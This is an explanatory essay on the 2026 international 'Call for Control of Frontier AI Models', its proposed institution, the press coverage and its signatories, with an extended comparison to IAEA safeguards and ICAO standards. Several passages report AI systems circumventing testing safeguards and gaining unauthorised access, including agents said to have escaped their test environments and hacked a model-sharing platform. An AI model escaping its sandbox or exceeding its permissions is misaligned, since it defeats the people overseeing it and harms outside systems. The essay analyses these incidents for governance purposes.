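# The international institution for frontier AI proposed in the September 2026 leaders' statement

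## What the September 2026 statement says and who signed it

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is a political statement about the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission published it on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, started the initiative and collected the signatures. The signatories want AI companies to test models before releasing them, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and the UN's member states to explore creating an international institution. No such institution exists. The official English text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026),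 is about two pages long, including the names, and discusses the institution in one sentence.

The Call uses several AI policy terms without defining them. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, so a model can lose the label as more capable ones appear. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. An evaluation is independent when the people who run it do not work for the developer and have enough access to judge the risks. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are public bodies that several governments have set up to evaluate advanced models.

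A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, for example in cyberattack or AI research, at which extra duties or consultations begin. Verification is checking, by means other states can trust, that a company or state has kept a promise or followed a rule, as when an inspector examines a site and reports on it. Enforcement is penalizing a company or state that breaks a rule, or making it stop, as when a regulator then fines the site's owner. Some of the press coverage of the Call treated verification and enforcement as the same thing.

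### How the Call came about

The initiative followed several warnings from people at American AI companies. In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought it more than 10 percent likely that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade. The Norwegian news agency NTB listed him alongside three chief executives who had recently voiced concern: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. In NTB's report of 16 September, carried by Digi.no as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had said they were about to lose control of what they made.

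NTB also mentioned an appeal by more than a thousand AI workers to slow development down. This was probably "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from 28 July. All 1,134 signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that they wanted government help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. This is a smaller demand than an actual slowdown, a distinction that NTB's one-line description blurred.

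About a week before the launch, Støre and Stubb agreed to front a joint appeal while at a European leaders' dinner about the Arctic in Rovaniemi, northern Finland. Støre described the following days as a rush of phone calls to many countries. He told NTB on launch day that he had also spoken to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and that Guterres welcomed the plan (Digi.no, *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll*, 2026). On Sunday 20 September, he was on his way to Canada to discuss it with Prime Minister Mark Carney.

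Støre sent Carney a text message and within ten minutes had his answer, "Of course. We're in", as Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* for The Wall Street Journal. Carney had a related idea for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Around the same time, he was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on the islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon off Newfoundland, while Macron's government pressed the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. The Call was thus one of several overlapping efforts, which its signatories acknowledge by welcoming "recently launched initiatives" on frontier risks, though they do not name any.

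Besides the warnings, the leaders wrote, a second reason for acting was that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities, and some had got into real-world systems without authorisation. A model circumvents testing safeguards when it gets round limits set by its testers, such as being confined to a computer with no internet connection. It exploits a vulnerability when it uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend. Unauthorised access to a real-world system affects somebody outside the test.

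The leaders did not give a company, model or date for any of the incidents, and neither did the Finnish presidency's launch-day press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The release cites recent warnings from researchers and the heads of the largest American AI companies. It also cites Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. The two documents do not identify which incidents the leaders had in mind, or whether all three phrases refer to the same case. This is a gap in the argument, because the incidents are the only evidence in the Call that does not rest on a forecast.

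### The requests to companies and to governments

The leaders ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", including testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They call the testing "mandatory", but a company that makes a test mandatory for its own staff can drop the rule a year later. Only a legislature or a regulator can make the test mandatory for the company, and the leaders do not mention legislation, though they may well expect it to follow. On the day of the launch, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said there was no choice but to regulate, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* for the broadcaster NRK.

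The rest of the request would also need rules on who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much access is sufficient. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished model learns less than one who can also read the developer's training records or try a version without its safety filters. The leaders want tests before deployment, but they don't say whether a model counts as deployed if the company's own engineers use it every day and no customer has seen it.

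Støre told NTB, in the Digi.no interview, that companies need routines for internal control and inspection, and need to be able to stop development that could be dangerous and raise the alarm about it. This is stronger than the Call, which contains nothing about stopping development.

The statement asks governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, for further work on common standards, more transparency, and a fairer spread of expertise. The most concrete item is "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". If a model broke into a hospital's network in one country, governments elsewhere would learn of it and could look for the same weakness at home. The statement leaves for later how serious an incident must be, who files the report, and who may read it.

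Countries "across all regions" should also have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". This reflects the leaders' promise in the opening paragraphs to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A country with no safety institute has to rely on evaluations done by others, which are of little use unless its government trusts the evaluator.

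Under the Call, governments are to "develop and coordinate" standards, and the proposed institution's functions include the ability to "set" them. The Call does not specify how the two would divide this work. Perhaps the governments' work is meant to contribute to the institution's, or to serve in the meantime until an institution exists.

### The request to UN member states

The leaders address the sentence about the institution to "UN member states". The 193 member states include the United States and China, whose leaders did not sign. The statement does not address the UN as an organisation, and it proposes no resolution to the General Assembly and no task for the secretary-general.

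Member states should "build on existing international mechanisms", which the statement again does not name. Likely candidates include the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but makes no rules, and its Global Dialogue, a meeting of all member states on AI governance first held in Geneva in July 2026. Another, outside the UN, is the International Network that national safety institutes have had since 2024 to align their testing methods. The phrase can be read in two ways. Building on existing mechanisms may be a separate task, worth doing even if no new institution is ever created, or the mechanisms may be the foundation for the new institution. NTB took the second reading in a fact box that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduced. A government that dislikes new organisations will prefer the first, which the English text does not rule out.

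The Call asks governments to "explore creating" an institution. A government could do this by discussing the institution, commissioning a study or sending a diplomat to a working group, even if it then concluded that the institution was a bad idea. Stubb used firmer words in the Finnish press release, where he encouraged member states to act so that "we would have" international bodies with the abilities in question. He used the plural, so he may not have a single organisation in mind.

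"An international institution" is just as vague. It could mean an organisation with its own treaty, staff and inspectors, a new office inside an existing agency, or a conference that meets when needed. When NTB's reporter asked Støre who would be responsible for taking the work forward, he said time would show whether it happens within the UN or more regionally. He pointed to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, where France was leading work on next steps. He said agreement there would bring in the United States.

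The statement calls for the institution to be "able to set standards" but does not specify who would have to follow them. Many international standards are voluntary; the International Organization for Standardization has published thousands that no state is obliged to adopt. Regulators can give such a standard force by copying it into law, and large customers can do so by insisting on it.

The institution should also "enable verification", which it could do without checking anything itself. It could publish test methods, accredit evaluators, or provide a secure place where one government shows another what its companies are doing, and leave the checks to national bodies. "Verify" would have implied an institution with inspectors. The leaders also don't specify who or what would be verified. Companies might be checked against the new standards, or states against their promises to one another,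 and these are very different undertakings. Stubb's Finnish version ties the verification to the standards, which is the natural reading, and he says the international bodies would monitor it.

The last function is to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Presumably a model would cross the threshold, and states would then meet to discuss it. Someone would first have to choose the threshold, measure the model against it, and tell the institution. The Call does not assign these tasks or specify what the states should do once they meet. They might compare evaluations, agree on precautions, or take no action.

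The Call does not give the institution any power of enforcement. With only the listed abilities, the institution could publish a standard, help others establish that a developer had ignored it, and call a meeting about the result, but it could not fine the developer, halt the training of a model or impose sanctions on a government. The leaders set no deadline for exploring the idea and no date for reporting back, and they offer no money. They do not assign the task to a UN organ or give even an example of a threshold, although the convening function cannot operate without a threshold.

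Speed probably explains some of this. A week of phone calls is enough to gather signatures for general principles, but governments as different as those of Iceland and the United Arab Emirates would have needed far longer to agree on a budget or inspection rights. A first diplomatic text like this mostly shows who is willing to talk. When NRK's interviewer asked what an appeal changes, Micaelsen partly conceded the point. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, because frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries.

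### How the press reported it

Much of the early coverage described the institution as stronger or more settled than it is in the statement. The headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) added that the leaders "seek UN-backed body to set safety standards", though the picture caption called a UN-backed institution only "possible". UN member states can create an institution that is neither part of the UN nor backed by it, and Støre had left that point open on the day of the launch. The closest thing to UN backing at that stage was Guterres's friendly reply by telephone.

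A second version added enforcement. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), relaying a report by Al Jazeera, kept the cautious verb and had the countries "exploring the creation of an international body", but said the body would "set and enforce standards". The Call mentions writing standards and calling meetings but not enforcement, so the word "enforce" gives the body a power to punish that the Call does not.

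AFP wrote, in the summary above The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), that leaders had "urged binding safety measures". This has some basis, since the leaders want testing to be mandatory. But the Call uses the word "mandatory" only in its request to companies, and nothing in it would bind a state.

The Norwegian version is the most interesting because the initiative began in Norway. According to NTB's fact box, the institution would be able to summon states that cross the limits set for them. The Norwegian verb, *innkalle*, can mean either "convene" or "summon", but the rest of the phrase changes the meaning. In the English text, states meet when a threshold is crossed, whereas in the fact box the institution calls in the particular states that crossed a limit, which makes it something like a disciplinary panel. Stubb's Finnish wording agrees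 with the English that states are called together when thresholds for AI performance are exceeded.

Other reports made smaller changes. Stanciuc (2026), writing in *The Next Web*, said in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the institution would set standards, "verify compliance" and convene states when capabilities cross "agreed-upon thresholds". Both guesses are reasonable, but the Call does not mention "compliance" or say that anyone would agree on the thresholds. Zeff and colleagues wrote of a suggestion to create "a global supervisory regime", which fairly describes what some of the leaders seem to want but goes further than what they signed.

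In the NTB interview, Støre, one of the sponsors, compared AI with nuclear technology and said the International Atomic Energy Agency's routines and control mechanisms make the world safer. The comparison may suggest inspections, but the Call mentions neither inspections nor the agency.

### Who signed

The launch list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen did not sign for a country.

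| Group | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU member states (8) | Denmark (Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen), Estonia (Prime Minister Kristen Michal), Finland (President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo), Germany (Chancellor Friedrich Merz), Ireland (Prime Minister Micheál Martin), Latvia (President Edgars Rinkēvičs), Netherlands (Prime Minister Rob Jetten), Spain (Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez) |
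| Rest of Europe, and Türkiye (4) | Iceland (Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir), Moldova (President Maia Sandu), Norway (Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre), Türkiye (Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan) |
| Asia and the Gulf (4) | Bahrain (Foreign Minister Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani), Kazakhstan (President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev), Singapore (Prime Minister Lawrence Wong), United Arab Emirates (Deputy Prime Minister and Foreign Minister Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan) |
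| Africa (2) | Kenya (President William Ruto), South Africa (President Cyril Ramaphosa) |
| North America and Oceania (2) | Canada (Prime Minister Mark Carney), Australia (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese) |
| EU institution | European Commission (President Ursula von der Leyen) |

Three of the signatories are foreign ministers, so "leaders' statement" is slightly generous. No Latin American government was on the list.

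Different totals appeared within a day. On 22 September, when the Dutch government also released the statement, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has the same number of countries in its headline, but its web address has 22. One more state may have joined overnight, or someone may have reached 21 by subtracting von der Leyen from the 22 names and overlooking Finland's second signature. By 24 September press reports gave 22 countries, with France among the later signatories. The statement remains open for endorsement, so any total needs a date. Only the launch figure of 20 countries and the Commission matches the published names.

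Which countries did not sign matters more than the exact number that did. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc went through the list on 22 September. The companies whose executives had raised the alarm are American, so the country whose law governs them had not signed. Støre accepted that progress would depend heavily on what China and the United States do. When NTB pressed him on Donald Trump's rejection of further regulation, he replied that one cannot begin by giving up.

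Von der Leyen's signature on a political statement does not commit the EU or its 27 member states to founding, joining or funding anything. She heads the Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes most EU legislation and negotiates many agreements with outside countries. But under the EU treaties the Council, where the member governments sit, authorises those negotiations and concludes the agreements, often with the European Parliament's consent. Eight of the 27 governments had signed for themselves at the launch.

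The signature conveys the Commission's own political support. This has some value for the request to governments and regional organisations, since the Commission can propose EU rules on testing and incident reporting. The Commission can do less about the institution, because that request is for UN member states and the European Union is only an observer at the UN. The national signatories took on no legal duty either, since they signed only a request to explore the proposed institution.

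## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works and how far the comparison holds

Støre's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, was one of several nuclear comparisons in the weeks around the Call. The speakers had different parts of the nuclear system in mind, and the IAEA is responsible for only some of them.

### Who compared AI with nuclear technology

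On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, urged governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. AFP published her interview as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she warned that the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons. She proposed an agreement between the United States and China. She spoke five days before the Call came out, so she was not endorsing the institution it proposes.

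The IAEA's inspectors check that civilian nuclear material, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, stays in civilian use. The agency does not regulate nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow limited theirs through treaties with each other, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. The missile treaty is a closer comparison for A-Baki's deal between two powers and for the "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" mentioned in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

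The day after A-Baki's interview, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made a looser comparison in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They offered nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as evidence that governments had managed global risks before. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders who had already asked for AI rules modelled on the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

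Guterres told the Security Council in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held manufacturers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But national regulators license nuclear power stations, and the IAEA has no say in whether one may open. A national nuclear regulator would therefore be a closer model than the IAEA for the licensing of frontier AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio requested from the Council on 23 September (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

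Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was more sceptical than any of them. In July he told РИА Новости that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He asked how anyone could put what was happening in Russia, China and the United States into one sack and pretend to govern it. He preferred some common criteria, plus minimum guarantees agreed with the leading companies, much as his agency works with Rosatom. Rosatom is a Russian state corporation, so that relationship is an odd model for dealing with private American developers. Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General, and promised to talk to everyone if elected (РИА Новости, *Гросси заявил, что при избрании генсеком ООН будет вести диалог со всеми*, 2026). He needed the votes of Russia, China and the United States, so he had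 little reason to propose supervising them, though his scepticism may have been sincere.

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" is older than these remarks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and that Guterres soon backed the idea. The founders wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, which is far more than the Call gives its institution.

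### What the agency is and who runs it

The United States proposed the agency in December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that an international body should take charge of some nuclear material and put it to use in farming, medicine and electricity. The agency opened in 1957. In 2026 the American position on AI was close to the reverse. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

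Article II of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, gives it two tasks: to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for any military purpose. Much of the agency's work falls under the first task. Its staff help hospitals set up radiotherapy and help farmers control insects by releasing sterile males, which gives countries with no reactors a reason to belong. The Call leaves such help to governments and regional organisations, so the institution it proposes would have less to offer poorer states than the IAEA does.

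An agency that both promotes and polices a technology can also have a conflict of interest. Largely for that reason, the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body. The IAEA still does both tasks, in different departments.

About 180 states belong to the agency. All of them meet once a year in the General Conference, but the 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board designates 13 members each year, chiefly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats for each region. The Board approves safeguards agreements, appoints the director general with the Conference's approval, and decides whether a country has broken its obligations. No member has a veto, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions.

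The agency also writes safety standards on matters from reactor design to the transport of radioactive sources. They bind the agency in its own operations and states in projects that the agency assists. Otherwise each government decides whether to adopt them, and many have copied them into national law. The Call's standard-setting function could work the same way.

Safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material, have more legal force, but only for states that accept them. A country's duty to admit inspectors comes from a separate safeguards agreement, not from IAEA membership. The NPT requires every member that did not have nuclear weapons when the treaty was drawn up to accept an agreement covering all its nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) offer lists of civilian facilities,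 and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so the agency inspects only particular facilities and materials there.

An AI agency built on the same terms as the IAEA would have its strongest powers in countries that have no frontier developer to inspect. The United States and China, whose laws govern the developers of the most capable models, are both among the five countries where the IAEA's inspection rights are weakest.

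The IAEA has a modest budget and staff. In the mid-2020s its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, of which about €160 million went to safeguards. Governments also made voluntary contributions. The agency had roughly 280 inspectors, who carried out around 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year.

### How a safeguards cycle works

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has a plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. The government first declares how much nuclear material the country holds and sends the agency the plant's design. The agency uses the design to divide the plant into accounting zones and choose the points where material must be measured as it moves. It can also visit to check that the plant matches the design.

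From then on the plant's operator keeps books, much as a bank does. The operator weighs and analyses what comes in and goes out, and a national authority passes the changes on to Vienna. About once a year the plant stops, and the staff measure everything in it. The agency then works out the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

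If the plant began with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200 and shipped 190, its records should show 510. If the staff find only 508, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Powder sticks to pipes and every scale has an error, so the missing material was not necessarily stolen. The agency checks whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain.

The operator's records might be false, so inspectors check them against what is in the plant. They compare the records with the government's reports, count containers, weigh a random selection, and measure the radiation from others with portable detectors. They send small samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a store. If nobody has, inspectors don't need to measure its contents again.

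The agency uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much effort a plant needs. This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
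| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it needs enriching first. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium is disputed. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a competent designer needs far less for a bomb. Measurement error is a further problem at large plants. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The annual balance alone can't rule out the diversion of a significant quantity there, so the agency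 has to rely on more frequent checks, cameras and its own instruments.

At the end of each year, the agency draws a conclusion for each country. If a country has only the standard agreement, the agency can conclude that the material the government declared stayed in peaceful use. Some countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that gives inspectors wider access and was created because of what they had missed in Iraq. For these countries, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which includes finding no sign of undeclared material. It had reached this broader conclusion for more than 70 countries by the mid-2020s.

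### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq was an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the agency the right to search anywhere in the country, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors caught up with a convoy removing some of the equipment. The declared material had been more or less in order, but the earlier inspections had missed the secret programme because they focused on what Iraq had chosen to declare.

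The agency responded with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They also let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up traces of uranium. The protocol took six years to agree and remains voluntary. About 140 countries had brought it into force by the mid-2020s.

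The North Korean case showed that the accounting could catch a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single round. The agency's samples indicated several rounds, and therefore more plutonium. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and in 1994 froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States.

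That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. The agency had done its job in 1993, but detection gave governments only a warning and some time, and the outcome depended on what they were willing to do.

Iran stayed in the treaty. In August 2002, an opposition group revealed the country's secret enrichment site at Natanz. The Board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed the first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. A 2015 agreement gave the inspectors unusually wide access in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then reduced the inspectors'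 access.

In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That is more than ten significant quantities, at about 42 kilograms each. Inspectors lost track of it. On 14 September 2026, a week before the Call, Grossi told the agency's General Conference that he had been forced to withdraw inspectors from Iran. Apart from one inspection of the Bushehr power station in June, they had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. He also told the Board that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

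So the model Støre praised was working badly in the case where governments most wanted it. Inspectors could still estimate the stock at 440.9 kilograms because they had measured it for years. No outside body has a comparable record of what the leading AI developers possess.

### What inspectors could count in AI

The comparison holds best for training models. Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Few companies can build such a data centre, and it is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest patterns. ASML depends on mirrors from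 Zeiss in Germany. The Dutch and German governments signed the Call, so the signatories control part of this supply chain.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a proposal on this concentration. National regulators would assess and approve large training projects in advance and collect reports on how data centres are used, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the regulators' work. A second agreement, modelled on the NPT, would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. I find this second agreement more interesting, though it is harder to negotiate.

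 It would give governments a practical reason to accept inspection, much as the NPT promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology.

An important difference between chips and plutonium is that chips do not end up in the product. Plutonium is the explosive part of a bomb, so whoever controls the plutonium controls the bomb. A trained model can be moved out of the data centre where it was made and run on other machines. The same chips are also used to forecast weather and recommend films, so inspectors can count them to learn what a site could do, but not what it did. Methods for determining what the chips were used for exist, but they are far less mature than the scales and seals that nuclear inspectors use.

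Private ownership of AI companies would not by itself prevent international oversight. Private companies run many nuclear power stations, in the United States and Japan for example, and the IAEA gains access to them through their governments, which pass the necessary laws. An AI agency could gain access to private AI companies in the same way, but only if their home states agreed.

### What inspectors could not count

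Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals the file can easily copy it, and a developer that publishes its weights can't recover the copies others have made. Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store's inventory. A thief who copied weights would leave the original file in place, so an inspector checking the inventory would find no loss.

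Controlling chips still has some value after a model is stolen, because the thief needs many chips to run a large model for many users. But running a few copies of the model may be enough for a cyberattack.

Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easiest to measure but only a rough guide to what the model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow more capable models each year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at a similar rate. Testing the model directly is better, but a model may fail to show a capability only because the testers did not find the right instructions or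 tools.

Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons generally use about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a good deal from a sample. But a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them has the same skill an attacker wants. Rules for AI would also have less time to settle, because a gap like the six years between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol would cover many generations of frontier models.

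Specialists have argued over these differences since 2023. An essay published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, lists Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who promoted an IAEA for AI, and Bill Drexel, Michael Depp and Ian J. Stewart among the nuclear experts who opposed the idea. The Carnegie Endowment expected several overlapping institutions to emerge instead of a single agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives three models for a body that sets standards and might monitor compliance. They are the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The last two spend much of their effort checking whether governments supervise their own industries properly, which does not require measuring quantities of a dangerous material.

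Most of this debate concerns safeguards, which exist to catch a government that secretly diverts material. But one of the incidents behind the Call resembled a reactor accident more than a diversion. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's Scientific Panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The nuclear system has a separate precedent for accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention at the IAEA that obliges a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross borders. The convention was adopted by that September and entered into force in October. The incident reporting that the Call requests would not require defining a significant quantity or counting chips.

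## Setting safety standards for frontier models

Setting standards demands less of governments than the Call's other functions do, because an institution can write a standard without inspecting a company or calling states to a meeting. It could also borrow from several existing texts. It would still have to decide what to standardise, and its standards would change little unless the United States and China used them.

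### What a standard could contain

The most obvious standard would name the tests a developer has to run before release, such as tests of whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. It would also have to set the test conditions, including the number of attempts. A model that fails a hacking task on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth, so two laboratories can run the same test and report opposite results. The standard would need to define evaluators' access just as precisely, for instance by giving them a version of the model without safety filters and twenty working days to test it.

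Other standards would cover the developer's own security. Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep the model away from other people's systems, and a standard could specify how to build one. Another could set how well a developer must protect a model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale for this in 2024, ranging from keeping out amateurs to withstanding the most capable state intelligence services. A disclosure standard would list the test results and known weaknesses that a developer has to publish or show to a regulator.

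All of these standards govern a process, so a developer that runs the tests properly can meet them whatever the results. A limit on results is stricter, because it rules out any model that has a specified capability. Aviation uses both kinds of standard. Airlines must keep maintenance records, which is a process requirement, and the maker of a new airliner must show that a full cabin of people can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, which is a required result.

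The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an earlier appeal by some 200 experts, proposes limits on results. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives two examples of behaviour it would prohibit: developing chemical weapons and self-replicating without human intervention. The campaign's website, *red lines*, calls for governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026. Governments could probably agree that no model should copy itself onto other people's computers, but it is harder to find a test that shows whether a particular model could. The wording of the leaders' statement allows both kinds of standard.

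### How civil aviation turns a draft into a rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has written international standards since the 1940s. A panel of specialists drafts each standard. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts, reviews the draft and sends it to all 193 member states, which usually have about three months to comment. After a second review, the Council, made up of 36 member states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. It takes effect some months later unless a majority of all member states object. The process normally takes about two years from the first review to the date when airlines must comply.

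No parliament has to ratify an ICAO standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, a state that finds a standard impracticable must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, and ICAO tells the other members. The United States publishes a long list of its differences. The system makes opting out of a standard public, although some governments notify late or not at all.

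ICAO can move faster in an emergency. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, its Council adopted a standard for cockpit doors that resist intruders and small-arms fire. Airlines had until 1 November 2003 to fit them on large passenger aircraft. The United States had already required such doors at home, which helped.

Much of the standards' force comes from Article 33, which requires states to recognise one another's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum. A country that falls below the minimum risks having its airlines barred from foreign airports.

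An AI institution could copy this procedure almost unchanged, but the incentive is harder to copy because a government can turn away a foreign aircraft more easily than it can keep people from using a foreign model over the internet. The nearest substitute is probably a promise by the governments of large markets to accept each other's evaluations, so that a developer that met the standard in Brussels would not have to repeat its tests in Singapore. The right to file differences might make the institution more acceptable to the United States, which opposes global governance of AI. But if the United States and China both filed differences on, say, the security of weights, the standard would apply to almost none of the developers that have frontier weights.

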